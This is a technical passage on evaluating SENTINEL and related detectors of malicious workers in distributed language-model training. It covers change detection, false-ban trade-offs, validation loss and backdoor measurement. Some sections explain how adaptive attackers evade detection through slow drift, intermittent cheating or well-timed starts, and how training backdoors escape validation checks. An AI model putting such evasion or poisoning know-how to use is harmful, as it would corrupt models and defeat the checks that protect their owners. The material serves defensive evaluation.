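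The test on rented machines was even shorter. It ran for only 2,500 steps to save money, and all the attacks started within that period. In one example, a worker began attacking around step 2,150, which left about 350 steps to detect it. SENTINEL banned that worker, but it might have needed longer to catch a weaker attacker that started at the same time.

The low recall in this test may therefore not be due only to weak attacks, since some of the missed attackers may have started too late to be banned. The results don't include latencies or starting times for individual attackers, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed.

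The simplest precaution is to start every attack at least *H* iterations before the run ends. If the evaluator also wants some later attacks, a table of the iterations at which each attacker started, was first flagged, was banned and was last observed is enough to calculate every measure in this section.

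## Set the threshold: faster bans against false bans

SENTINEL could cut its latency for obvious attackers from about five iterations to one by banning every worker at its first flag. But this would ban about a third of the honest workers during a 5,000-step run, even if false flags were no more frequent than the target of one in 10,000. A latency is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Raising the ban threshold prevents some false bans but delays justified ones, and statistical theory can be used to work out how much delay a given reduction in false alarms requires.

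### Page's cumulative sum

Quickest change detection deals with a stream of observations whose distribution changes at an unknown moment. The detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. For a single worker, the observations could be its distances from the moving average, and the change is the start of its attack.

The standard algorithm is Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total *S* of the evidence against the worker, which starts at zero:

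Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ))).

Here f₀ is the probability density of an observation *x* from an honest worker, and f₁ is the density from an attacker. The logarithm is positive if *x* is more typical of an attacker and negative if it is more typical of an honest worker. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. The total can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't behave well for a long time to build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

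Suppose honest observations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack moves the mean to 1. The logarithm then simplifies to *x* − 0.5. If the total starts at 0 and the observations are 0.3, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.7, the total after each observation is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.5.

The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to a false alarm, the average number of steps before an alarm when no change ever happens. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) also gives its reciprocal, the false-alarm rate. For CUSUM, this time grows exponentially with the threshold *h*. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) uses e^h as a lower bound on this time for a variant of CUSUM, so setting *h* = ln γ ensures a mean of at least γ steps.

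After the attack begins, the total rises by an average of *D* per step. *D* is the information per observation, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit here is the nat. It measures how easily one observation distinguishes an attacker from an honest worker. Dividing the threshold by the average rise gives a first-order rule:

delay ≈ ln(mean time to a false alarm) / D.

For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, *D* is μ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per step. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 18 steps.

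That is the false-alarm rate for one worker. With 100 honest workers, the system would have a false alarm about every 100 steps. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) handles the same problem for network links by running one CUSUM per link and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold, which is set at ln((*n* + 1)γ) for *n* links. For 100 workers and γ = 10,000, the threshold is 13.8 and the delay is about 28 steps.

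| Shift in standard deviations | Information per step | Delay, 1 worker | Delay, 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 nats | 5 steps | 7 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 18 steps | 28 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.125 nats | 74 steps | 111 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.005 nats | 1,842 steps | 2,765 steps |

The rule is an approximation and can be off by several steps, but it shows that preventing false alarms adds little delay when the attack is conspicuous. For a shift of one standard deviation, the ten extra steps reduce the expected number of false bans among 100 honest workers over 4,000 steps from about 33 to 0.4. But halving the shift quadruples the delay, so a detector could quickly catch an attacker that shifts its results by a tenth of a standard deviation only if the organiser accepted constant false alarms.

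### Average delay and worst-case delay

The delay also depends on when the attack starts. CUSUM raises the alarm sooner if its total is already at 3 when the attack starts than if it is at zero. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no procedure with a given mean time to a false alarm has the shortest expected delay for every starting time.

In 1971 Lorden proposed judging detectors by their expected delay in the worst case, over all starting times and all observations before the start. He proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal on this measure when false alarms are rare. The 2021 survey notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal, but calls the measure pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a milder version by Moshe Pollak, which keeps the worst starting time but averages over the earlier observations.

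The choice of measure can change which detector performs better. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites a study of two algorithms with equal, low false-alarm rates. CUSUM was faster when the change came at the very start, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure was faster when it came much later. A test in which every attack begins right after the warm-up could therefore favour a different detector from a test with late attacks.

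Dolatabadi and colleagues report average and median latencies over attackers that start at random times. These figures apply to an attacker that knows nothing about the detector. An attacker that can estimate its own record of violations will start when that record is clean, so the organiser should expect a latency closer to Lorden's worst case.

### Where training breaks the assumptions

Basic CUSUM assumes that observations are independent and that the distributions for honest and malicious workers are known. Neither assumption holds in a training run, because each step's results resemble those of the step before and the activations change as the model learns. If the honest mean drifted by one standard deviation, CUSUM would flag most honest workers as malicious within a few dozen steps.

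Some extensions relax these requirements. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* estimates the unknown distribution after the change from recent observations, and *Quickest Change Detection* cites work on observations that depend on one another. SENTINEL deals with drift by recalculating its thresholds from recent distances, but an attacker that changes its results slowly enough can move the thresholds along with it.

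An attacker that adapts is harder to catch, because the theory doesn't account for an attacker choosing how and when to change its results. In the example with 100 workers, CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from every observation. An attacker that shifts its results by only 0.2 therefore lowers its total by 0.3 per step on average, and will probably avoid an alarm for several thousand steps. An attacker could also cheat at full strength in only every fourth step. Each false result adds 0.5 to the total on average, but the three honest results that follow subtract up to 1.5.

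A detector tuned for smaller shifts would catch the first of these attackers, but more slowly than the basic rule catches an obvious one. There is always some level below which an attacker is safe. For a fixed threshold τ, Dolatabadi and colleagues derive that a change in the activations escapes a flag if its size is at most

τ / (L · (1 + γ)),

where γ is now the share of attackers at the stage and *L* measures how strongly the distance reacts to a change. Doubling the threshold doubles the size of the change that is certain to pass.

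### SENTINEL's flag threshold

SENTINEL sets its flagging limits using a multiple *k* of the interquartile range of recent distances, rather than CUSUM. After each iteration, the software checks what share of those distances would fall outside the limits. If the share is above a target, it multiplies *k* by 1.1 for activations or 1.01 for gradients in the standard setup, up to ten times in a row. If the share is far below the target, it reduces *k* in similar steps.

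The targets differ by a factor of 500 across the published setups:

| Setup | Target for activations | Target for gradients |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, 0.25 billion parameters, 96 workers | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters, 128 workers | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters, 256 workers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3, 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The lowest targets are finer than the software can measure. In the standard setup, a window of 100 steps from eight workers holds at most 800 distances, so a single distance outside the limits makes the rate at least 0.00125. Targets of 0.0001 and 0.001 therefore both allow no distances outside the limits. The window also contains only distances that passed the test when they arrived, so it understates how often honest workers are flagged.

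Dolatabadi and colleagues calibrated the settings in preliminary experiments on each setup. An organiser with a new model would have to do the same, or reuse old settings and hope that they transfer. In two tests, the researchers reused the standard model's settings on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. With DeepSeek-V3, SENTINEL had a precision of 94.6% and a recall of 97.2%, which fits 35 of 36 attackers caught and 2 false bans. With Llama-4, it had a precision of 73.5% and a recall of 92.3%, which fits 36 of 39 attackers caught and 13 false bans. The false bans removed about 3% of the honest workers under test in the DeepSeek-V3 run and 20% in the Llama-4 run.

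### The violation counter

A ban normally takes five flags. If SENTINEL flags a worker with probability *q* in each step, five flags take 5/*q* steps on average. The rule that 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation has a large effect on workers that SENTINEL flags rarely, but almost none on those it flags often. The right-hand column below assumes that flags are independent and that every further 100 clean steps cancel another violation.

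| Chance of a flag per step | Five flags, nothing cancelled | Ban with cancelled violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| 20% | 25 steps | 25 steps |
| 5% | 100 steps | about 100 steps |
| 2% | 250 steps | about 280 steps |
| 1% | 500 steps | about 880 steps |
| 0.5% | 1,000 steps | about 6,200 steps |

The counter therefore has a fairly sharp cutoff at a flag rate of around 1%. Over a 5,000-step run, it will probably ban workers well above that rate and keep those well below it, whether or not they are honest.

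These figures also show that SENTINEL's actual rates of false flags differ from its targets. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the target for gradients is 5%. At that rate, SENTINEL would ban an honest worker after about 100 steps on average, yet it banned none in several runs of that setup. One likely reason is a separate rule that keeps the threshold a minimum distance from the median, whatever the target. To know the rate of false flags, an evaluator has to count them in a clean run.

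The counter uses less information than CUSUM because it counts a submission just over the threshold and one 90 times over it as one violation each. SENTINEL partly compensates with an immediate ban at about 100 times the threshold. CUSUM needs no such exception, because a single very large deviation can push its total past the threshold. However, CUSUM requires the probability of each deviation, while the counter only requires a check of whether the deviation is unusual. Because the distributions are unknown in a training run, this is a good reason to accept the counter's loss of information.

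With a limit of three violations instead of five, SENTINEL would ban an attacker about 40 steps sooner if it flags that attacker in 5% of steps. But three false flags in close succession would then be enough to ban an honest worker. SENTINEL's false flags seem to come in clusters, so false bans could rise sharply.

### The warm-up

SENTINEL usually starts flagging workers after 1,000 training steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested earlier starts. Recall was high from the beginning, but precision was low because early training is volatile and the thresholds aren't yet reliable. Precision stabilized after roughly 1,000 steps.

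The attackers in this test added "invisible" noise to their activations, an attack that SENTINEL catches every time in the standard experiments. High recall after a short warm-up is therefore expected, and the test doesn't show how well SENTINEL would catch a weaker attack. Volatile early steps could make the thresholds too narrow, which would catch more attackers but also more honest workers, or too wide, which would catch fewer of both.

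A long warm-up slows training, because only trusted machines can take part. In an example from the paper, the organiser starts a 40-layer model on 40 machines of its own and later adds seven more copies run by volunteers. If each step covered the same amount of data throughout, a 1,000-step warm-up would take as long as 8,000 steps at full speed. That would more than double the time a 5,000-step run takes, but add only 7% to a 100,000-step run.

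Such a warm-up would also give the detector less data to learn from than the experiments did, because they had eight honest workers at each stage from the first step and the example has one. If the organiser's machines are all alike, their results may also vary less than those of volunteers. The thresholds could then be too narrow when the public joins, and the first honest volunteers could be wrongly banned. An organiser could reduce this risk by recording flags without banning anyone for a few hundred steps after opening the run, but attackers would also stay in for that long.

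### Random recomputation

With an audit that repeats a worker's computation, the delay comes instead from waiting for a check. Suppose an audit catches a cheating worker with probability 0.02 in each step. The chance that the worker is still active after *t* steps is 0.98^t. The mean latency is 1/0.02, or 50 steps, the median is 35, and the 95th percentile is 149. With 24 attackers, the system would take about 187 steps on average to catch them all.

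If a repeated computation always gives exactly the same result, an honest worker can't fail an audit. The organiser can then reduce latency by repeating more work, which takes more computing power but doesn't cause false bans. Repeating 2% of all work gives a mean latency of 50 steps, and a mean of 6 steps would require repeating about 17%. But if different types of graphics cards give slightly different results, the auditor has to allow some deviation, and must again choose a threshold.

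If each step has a 2% chance of being audited, an attacker has a 90% chance of surviving its first five steps, so audits are a poor defence against attacks that ruin a model within a few iterations. SENTINEL usually bans an obvious attacker within those five steps. But an audit can catch a false result even if it looks normal. SENTINEL never banned the attackers that flipped the signs of gradients on C4, while auditing 2% of the work would catch them after 50 steps on average. Using both methods would cover more attacks than using either alone.

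### A limit on the share of false bans

SENTINEL's settings give no guarantee about how many bans are false. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides one for data parallelism by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the share of bans that hit honest workers, averaged over many repetitions. If the detector bans nobody, the share counts as zero.

The method works in four steps:

1. Each worker splits its data at random into two halves and computes a gradient on each.
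2. A trusted central machine uses the gradients from the first halves to calculate a robust average.
3. It measures how far each worker's two gradients lie from that average, and multiplies the two deviations together to get a score. An honest worker's deviations are independent random errors, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A malicious worker's gradients both deviate in the same direction, so its score is large and positive.
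4. It bans every worker whose score is at least *L*, the smallest positive threshold ℓ for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −ℓ) / (number of scores ≥ ℓ) ≤ α.

The last step uses the negative scores to estimate how many workers with positive scores are honest. If one score lies below −ℓ and 20 lie above ℓ, the estimate is that 2 of those 20 workers, or 10%, are honest. With a limit α of 10%, the central machine could ban all 20. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of the scores, only that honest scores are symmetric around zero. If they are exactly symmetric, the false discovery rate is at most α. Otherwise it can exceed α by an amount that depends on the asymmetry. The proofs also assume that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution and that the robust average is accurate.

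Qian and colleagues tested the method on image classification, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), with 10% of the workers malicious and α set to 10%. In one attack, the malicious workers computed gradients from altered data. In the other, they sent the honest workers' average gradient, reversed and shrunk to a fifth of its size. Each cell gives the false discovery rate followed by recall, averaged over 500 repetitions.

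| Method | Altered data, MNIST | Altered data, CIFAR10 | Reversed gradients, MNIST | Reversed gradients, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI with a filtering average | 6.8% / 98.1% | 5.5% / 81.7% | 6.3% / 99.6% | 5.4% / 100% |
| Krum | 27.1% / 93.8% | 52.5% / 59.4% | 75.2% / 31.9% | 78.9% / 26.4% |
| FABA | 25.2% / 96.2% | 50.6% / 61.8% | 88.5% / 14.8% | 96.1% / 4.9% |
| Zeno | 26.2% / 94.8% | 54.8% / 56.5% | 88.3% / 15.0% | 95.2% / 6.0% |
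| RMDP-BH | 88.3% / 99.9% | 54.1% / 84.6% | 89.2% / 96.2% | 79.6% / 7.6% |

ByMI stayed within its limit in all four tests. A version that used the geometric median as its robust average slightly exceeded the limit in some tests, reaching at most 10.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to Krum, FABA and Zeno because Qian and colleagues had each of them ban 1.2 times the true number of attackers, so even a perfect ranking would have had a false discovery rate of about 17%. This explains much of the gap on MNIST with altered data, but not the rates of 75% or more.

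A statistical guarantee can fail when the assumptions behind it are wrong. RMDP-BH also aims for a false discovery rate of 10%, using the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but it relies on an approximate formula for the distribution of honest scores. The formula was so inaccurate here that most of RMDP-BH's bans were of honest workers.

ByMI's rule can make bans impossible in small systems. The numerator of its fraction is never less than 1, so with α at 10% the method has to ban at least ten workers or nobody. It therefore can't ban anyone at a pipeline stage with eight workers, and in a larger group it can't ban a lone attacker without also banning at least nine honest workers. Pooling the scores from several stages might get around this, but one false activation would affect many of the pooled scores, so the guarantee might no longer hold.

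The experiments also measured detection only in the first iteration, so they don't measure latency. Repeating the test in every iteration would weaken the protection for honest workers. Once all the attackers are gone, any further ban is false, and the guarantee only limits the chance of a false ban to 10% per iteration. In the worst case, the mean time to a false alarm would be ten iterations, and each false alarm would remove at least ten honest workers. Limiting the false discovery rate suits a single round of bans, but over thousands of rounds the organiser also needs to limit false bans over time, as in quickest change detection.

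Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, avoid repeated tests by judging workers once. Their system has no central machine, and each worker exchanges its version of the model with its neighbours. The workers first train for a while with an existing robust method. Each then tests its neighbours with scores like ByMI's, on data held out from this first phase, and stops accepting results from those it suspects. Ordinary training continues over the remaining connections.

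Unlike SENTINEL's warm-up, this first phase includes the attackers, so robust aggregation has to withstand the attack until the test. Zhang and colleagues prove that training afterwards converges at the same rate, up to a constant, as it would without attackers, and they report that the method identified malicious machines accurately in their experiments. The proof requires honest workers to have data from the same distribution and to remain connected to one another. Because the method tests workers only once, a worker that behaves honestly until the test is over can attack for the rest of the run.

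### Draw a curve of latency against false bans

Changing a detector's threshold changes both its latency and its rate of false bans, so a published latency describes only one setting. SENTINEL, for example, had a shorter latency against 10% sign flipping on FineWeb than on C4, but it also made 23 false bans on FineWeb and none on C4, so the shorter latency doesn't show better detection.

Dolatabadi and colleagues varied β, the memory of the moving averages, which could have provided part of a curve of false bans against latency. Recall was 100% at all three values above zero, while precision was 94.7% with β at 0.6, 100% at the usual values and 90.0% at 0.99. The results don't include latencies, so readers can't tell whether the additional false bans came with faster detection.

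To draw the curve, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a setting to vary, such as SENTINEL's multiple *k* or its limit of five violations, and fix everything else.
2. For each value, run the training without attackers and record the share of honest workers banned.
3. Repeat the runs with attackers, using the same seeds and starting times for every value. Record the latency up to a fixed horizon, with missed attackers included, and the share of honest workers banned.
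4. Plot latency against the share of honest workers banned, with one curve for clean runs and one for runs under attack.

Saving every worker's distances and applying different thresholds to them afterwards would take much less compute than repeating the training. But a flag or ban changes the gradients and the moving averages, so the saved distances are only valid up to the first decision that the new threshold would change. They can still help find a promising range of settings, which the evaluator should then test in full runs.

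The scale for false bans should be logarithmic. According to the first-order rule, each tenfold reduction in false alarms then adds the same number of steps, 2.3/*D*, and CUSUM's curve is roughly a straight line. A curve that bends upwards means that the detector pays more and more for each reduction. Here are two invented detectors:

| Honest workers banned per run | Latency of detector A | Latency of detector B |
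|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 12 |
| 1% | 35 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 28 |

Detector B is faster than detector A when both have a false-positive rate of 1%. But if their papers reported only a latency of 6 for A and 20 for B, A would look more than three times as fast. Neither detector is better at every setting, so the organiser has to decide how many false bans are acceptable before choosing one.

To compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, the evaluator should tune each one to that rate on clean runs and then keep those settings for the final test. Tuning on the attacks used in that test would understate the latencies. The detectors' false-positive rates may still differ under attack, because undetected attackers can cause false bans, so the evaluator should report those rates next to the latencies. Measuring a very low rate takes many clean runs, so for a system of about 100 workers,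 a comparison at 1% is more realistic than one at 0.1%.

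## What validation loss hides when it is reported alone

A detector is meant to protect a model, and validation loss measures how well the protected model predicts new text, which its owner probably cares about more than precision or recall. Loss is also the natural measure for robust aggregation, because it doesn't ban workers and there are no bans to count.

Loss can reveal failures that a count of bans understates. When Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL's distance measures one at a time against mixed attacks, two of the measures had similar F1 scores. The counts below are inferred from the percentages, assuming 36 attackers.

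| Distance measure | Attackers banned | Honest workers banned | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | 32 | 13 | 79.0% | 3.883 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | 27 | 9 | 75.0% | 10.274 |

The second model was nearly useless, since random guessing gives a loss of 11.76. F1 weights every attacker equally, and the attackers this version missed were probably among the most destructive.

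The text has to be held out from training, because attackers can harm a model's performance on new data more than its fit to the training data suggests. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, compare Byzantine workers, which can send anything, with workers that follow the protocol but train on corrupted data. Earlier theory gave similar guarantees on training loss in both cases. Boudou and colleagues prove that the guarantees on new data differ. With *f* misbehaving workers out of *n*, the extra sensitivity to a single training example, which limits how well the model generalises, is proportional to

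f / (n − f)

for corrupted data. For Byzantine workers that make up at least a third of the total, it can grow at least as fast as

√(f / (n − 2f)).

If *f* rises from 40 to 49 out of 100 workers, the first expression grows by 44%, while the second becomes 3.5 times as large. The proof shows why a good training loss isn't enough, but it covers only convex loss functions and one robust aggregation rule under data parallelism, so it doesn't predict the loss of a language model trained in a pipeline.

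### False bans barely change the loss

In three of SENTINEL's tests on FineWeb, attackers flipped the signs of a random 1%, 10% or 30% of their activations. SENTINEL banned all 24 attackers each time, but the number of false bans varied widely.

| Signs flipped | Precision | Honest workers banned | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 3.825 |
| 10% | 51.1% | 23 | 3.829 |
| 30% | 92.3% | 2 | 3.826 |

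The two clean runs on FineWeb ended at a validation loss of 3.818 with SENTINEL and 3.840 without it. The run with 23 false bans ended between these values, so a reader who saw only the loss would have no reason to suspect a problem.

False bans have little effect on loss here because the workers at a stage share the same parameters and train on random portions of the same text. Banning one removes some computing power but no particular kind of data.

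Banning honest workers slows training. SENTINEL made 47 bans in the 10% test. If all of them were at the 13 stages under test, each stage kept an average of 4.4 of its 8 workers. If the remaining workers took over all the work, an average stage would take about 1.8 times as long per step. Banning only the 24 attackers would have made each step take 1.3 times as long. The loss after 5,000 steps could be the same in both cases.

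The simulation may also understate how much bans disrupt training. Data follows a fixed path through the 13 stages. If bans only removed workers, even 24 bans in random places would leave each path about a 3% chance of staying intact. Training continued normally, so the software must have replaced or bypassed the banned workers. On volunteers' machines, someone would have to supply the replacements.

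### A weak attack makes any defence look good

A low loss under attack proves little if the attack would have done little harm anyway. The following results are from C4, where the clean run without SENTINEL ended at 3.821. The last column is the share of the attack's harm that SENTINEL prevented:

(loss without defence − loss with defence) / (loss without defence − clean loss).

| Attack | Loss without defence | Loss with SENTINEL | Harm prevented |
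|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in place of activations | 11.761 | 3.809 | 100% |
| Random offset added to activations | 3.892 | 3.830 | 87% |
| "Invisible" noise in gradients, 90% setting | 4.218 | 3.968 | 63% |
| All gradient signs reversed | 3.893 | 3.893 | 0% |

With SENTINEL, the zeros and the random offset led to almost the same loss, but SENTINEL prevented a rise of almost 8 with the zeros and only 0.06 with the offset. The last two rows are even more misleading, because the loss was lower when attackers reversed their gradients than when they added noise, although SENTINEL banned none of the attackers in the first case and prevented most of the harm from the noise.

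The share of harm prevented becomes unreliable when the attack is weak. If the defended loss for the random offset were 0.02 higher or lower, the 87% would become 59% or 115%. An evaluation should therefore report the losses as well as the percentage.

Small differences in loss still matter, because loss is a logarithm. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The clean run's loss of 3.821 corresponds to a perplexity of about 46, and 3.892 to about 49. An attack that raises the loss by 0.07 is weak compared with one that ruins the model, but it still raises perplexity by 7%.

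In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six common weaknesses in the experiments. About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy to learn that a model can resist some attacks without any defence. About 40% used simple attacks, such as random numbers or flipped signs, instead of stronger ones that were already available.

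The review also describes an attack that had no effect on plain averaging. The experiment used text from Stack Overflow, had more than 340,000 users as participants and selected 50 of them in each round. Any defence would have seemed to work perfectly in that test, including one that did nothing.

The choice of training method can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. About 40% of the papers used FedSGD, which converges more slowly than the usual FedAvg. Khan and colleagues point out that slower training gives attackers more time to do damage. The undefended model then performs worse than it would in a modern system, which makes the defence appear more effective.

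The strength of an attack also depends on the system. Sending random numbers counts as a simple attack in federated learning, but when attackers sent them as activations in SENTINEL's pipeline, the loss on C4 without a defence rose to 7.778. An evaluator therefore has to run each attack without the defence to measure its strength, rather than rely on its reputation.

### Harm to a few inputs

Validation loss is an average over many pieces of text. If an attack affects a fraction *q* of them and raises their loss by Δ, the average rises by only *q*Δ. Suppose 1% of the held-out text is about medicine, and an attack raises the loss on that text by 1. The model's perplexity on medical text would be 2.7 times as high, but its average loss would rise by 0.01.

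Khan and colleagues similarly criticize overall accuracy in federated learning because it can hide poor results for individual participants or rare classes of data. Yet only two of the 50 papers evaluated participants separately. For a language model, an evaluator could report the loss separately by language, subject or source.

A backdoor is the extreme case. It makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a rare phrase. If the trigger doesn't occur in the held-out text, *q* is zero, and the backdoor can leave the validation loss unchanged. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (2023) notes that backdoors often don't show up in normal testing.

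Validation can miss even a trigger that occurs in the held-out text. Dolatabadi and colleagues set aside 100,000 samples of text and drew 160 per data-parallel worker for each validation, or 1,280 in the standard setup. If one sample in 10,000 contained a trigger, the chance of drawing at least one such sample would be about 12%. If one were drawn and its loss rose by 8, the average loss would rise by only 0.006.

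In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well backdoors work under realistic conditions. They ran six attacks on image, text and tabular data. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 participants were malicious, and participants differed in their data, computing power and connections. In each round, the server selected 10 participants at random and combined their updates by plain averaging, without a defence.

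Earlier papers usually reported a backdoor's final-round success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen answer. Over the last 10% of rounds, Chen and colleagues measure the average success rate, how much it varies, and the model's accuracy on normal inputs.

Some attacks did lower accuracy on normal inputs. On the tabular dataset Purchase100, an attack called DBA reached a high success rate at one particular share of attackers, but the model's accuracy collapsed at the same time, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem. Other attacks reached high success rates with little loss of accuracy, including EdgeCase on the tabular dataset Texas100 and the stronger attacks on two text datasets, IMDB and AGNews. These are the backdoors an organiser should worry about most, and accuracy was least useful for detecting them.

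The experiments also showed that idealised tests exaggerate the danger. Several attacks that had succeeded almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unstable under realistic conditions or failed on some datasets. One reason is that attackers can't take part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server selects 10% of participants per round, a participant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking five rounds in a row.

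That figure is correct for a single participant, but it understates what a group can do. If 10 of the 100 participants are malicious, the server selects at least one of them in about 67% of rounds. The chance that this happens five rounds in a row is about 13%. In a training pipeline like SENTINEL's, random selection offers no protection, because every worker takes part in every step until it is banned.

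SENTINEL's losses are not evidence for or against its resistance to backdoors. Dolatabadi and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors out of scope, and they assume that honest workers run the first layer and the last two, partly to rule out poisoned inputs and labels. To test a defence against backdoors, an evaluator must plant a known one and measure how often the trigger works after training. This is possible in a staged attack but not in a public run, where only the attacker knows the trigger.

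### Temporary damage

A model can recover from an attack before training ends, so an evaluator should also look at the loss during the run. In SENTINEL's tests on mixture-of-experts models, the training loss rose after a round of attacks began, while the validation loss kept falling much as it did in the clean run.

The rise in training loss doesn't prove that the attacks damaged the model, because the attackers help process the training batches, and a false activation can raise the loss immediately even if the parameters are intact. Plotting both training and validation loss helps to tell whether the model was damaged. If only the training loss rises, the attack may have spoiled a few batches, but if the validation loss rises too, the attack has probably damaged the model itself.

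Chen and colleagues recommend averaging over the last 10% of rounds, which makes the result less dependent on one lucky or unlucky reading. In a 5,000-step run, the average would cover the last 500 steps. With 100 rounds, their printed formula adds up 11 values and divides by 10, so a backdoor that worked every time would score 110%. Dividing by the number of values included corrects this.

An average over the end of the run still misses earlier damage. An evaluator can capture that damage by reporting the average and largest gap in validation loss between the attacked run and the clean run, using every validation since the first attack. Suppose the attacked run's loss is 0.5 above the clean run's for 200 of 4,000 steps and then recovers completely. The final gap is zero, the average gap is 0.025 and the largest gap is 0.5.

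The timing of an attack also affects how much harm it can do. The learning rate determines how far each step moves the parameters, and in SENTINEL's standard runs it appears to fall linearly to zero over the last 80% of training. By iteration 4,411, when one of the sign-flipping attackers started, the rate would have been about 15% of its peak. A late attack can look mild because the model is changing slowly by then. To compare two attacks by their effect on the loss, an evaluator should start them at the same iterations.

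### Lost speed and idle workers

A comparison of losses after the same number of steps doesn't show how long those steps took. At SENTINEL's published speed, 5,000 steps take about 10.5 hours. A defence that duplicates all the work would need about 21 hours, but its final loss could be identical. Evaluations should therefore also compare losses after equal training time.

Loss can also fail to reveal workers that skip part of their work. Suppose one of the eight workers at a stage sends correct activations and backward gradients but submits zeros when the workers average their parameter gradients. This saves it roughly a third of its computation. If the other seven submit similar gradients, the average shrinks to seven-eighths of its proper size. AdamW divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the step would be almost the same. The main effect is that this stage learns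 from 84 text sequences per step instead of 96.

SENTINEL doesn't check that exchange, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list free-riding as a separate threat that their work doesn't primarily address. Free-riding may do no visible harm to the model, but it matters if the organiser pays participants for their contributions. If many workers free-ride, the model also learns from far less data than the organiser thinks.

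Dolatabadi and colleagues found no visible effect on the training or validation curves when a verifier temporarily replaced an honest worker's gradients with the moving average. This suggests that a missing contribution has little effect on the loss, which is reassuring for the model's owner but makes the curves a poor way to check whether each worker is contributing.

### Random variation and other confounds

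Two runs of the same experiment rarely end with the same loss. In SENTINEL's repeats with five seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.004 to 0.008, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large. If each setup is run only once, their losses would have to differ by more than about 0.01 to 0.02 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Even this range is uncertain, because five seeds are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, and the true values could be two or three times as large. The two clean runs on FineWeb differed by 0.022, although SENTINEL apparently banned nobody in the run where it was active. On C4, the difference was only 0.002.

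An attacked run can therefore end with a lower loss than a clean one. With Llama-4, the loss was 3.617 under attack and 3.628 in the clean run, even though SENTINEL had missed three attackers and banned 13 honest workers. The attack is unlikely to have improved the model. Noise could also hide a small harmful effect, so a loss close to the clean run's doesn't prove that the attack did no harm. Repeating each condition five times would roughly halve the smallest difference that an evaluator can detect.

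Bans are another confound. If a stage loses two of its eight workers and nobody takes over their work, its gradient is computed from 72 sequences per step instead of 96, and the random error in that gradient grows by about 15%. A slightly higher loss could come from this smaller batch rather than from corrupted results. To separate the two, an evaluator could repeat the clean run and remove the same number of honest workers at the same iterations.

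Short runs make the results harder to generalise. The standard run processes about 490 million tokens, less than one for each of the model's 574 million parameters. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained two models for 30,000 steps. With SENTINEL, the attacked Llama-3 runs ended with a validation loss between 0.003 and 0.010 above that of the clean runs. For NanoGPT, the gap was between 0.021 and 0.097. The reason for the larger gap is unclear, because the two models differ in size and architecture and there was only one run of each kind. But a small gap for one model evidently does not guarantee a small gap for another.

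### The four runs that make a loss informative

To interpret the loss of a defended model under attack, an evaluator needs three other runs for comparison. The FineWeb test with 10% of activation signs flipped has all four:

| | No defence | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.840 | 3.818 |
| Attack | 4.716 | 3.829 |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- The attack raised the loss of the undefended model by 0.876, so the test was not a weak one.
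- Without an attack, the loss was 0.022 lower with SENTINEL than without it. SENTINEL has no obvious way to improve a clean run, so this is probably random variation, and there is no sign that the defence itself does harm.
- With SENTINEL on, the attack raised the loss by 0.011, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

All four runs should use the same starting parameters, training data order and number of steps, and the two attacked runs should have the same attackers, starting at the same times. Even then, a reader could not infer the 23 false bans from the four losses.

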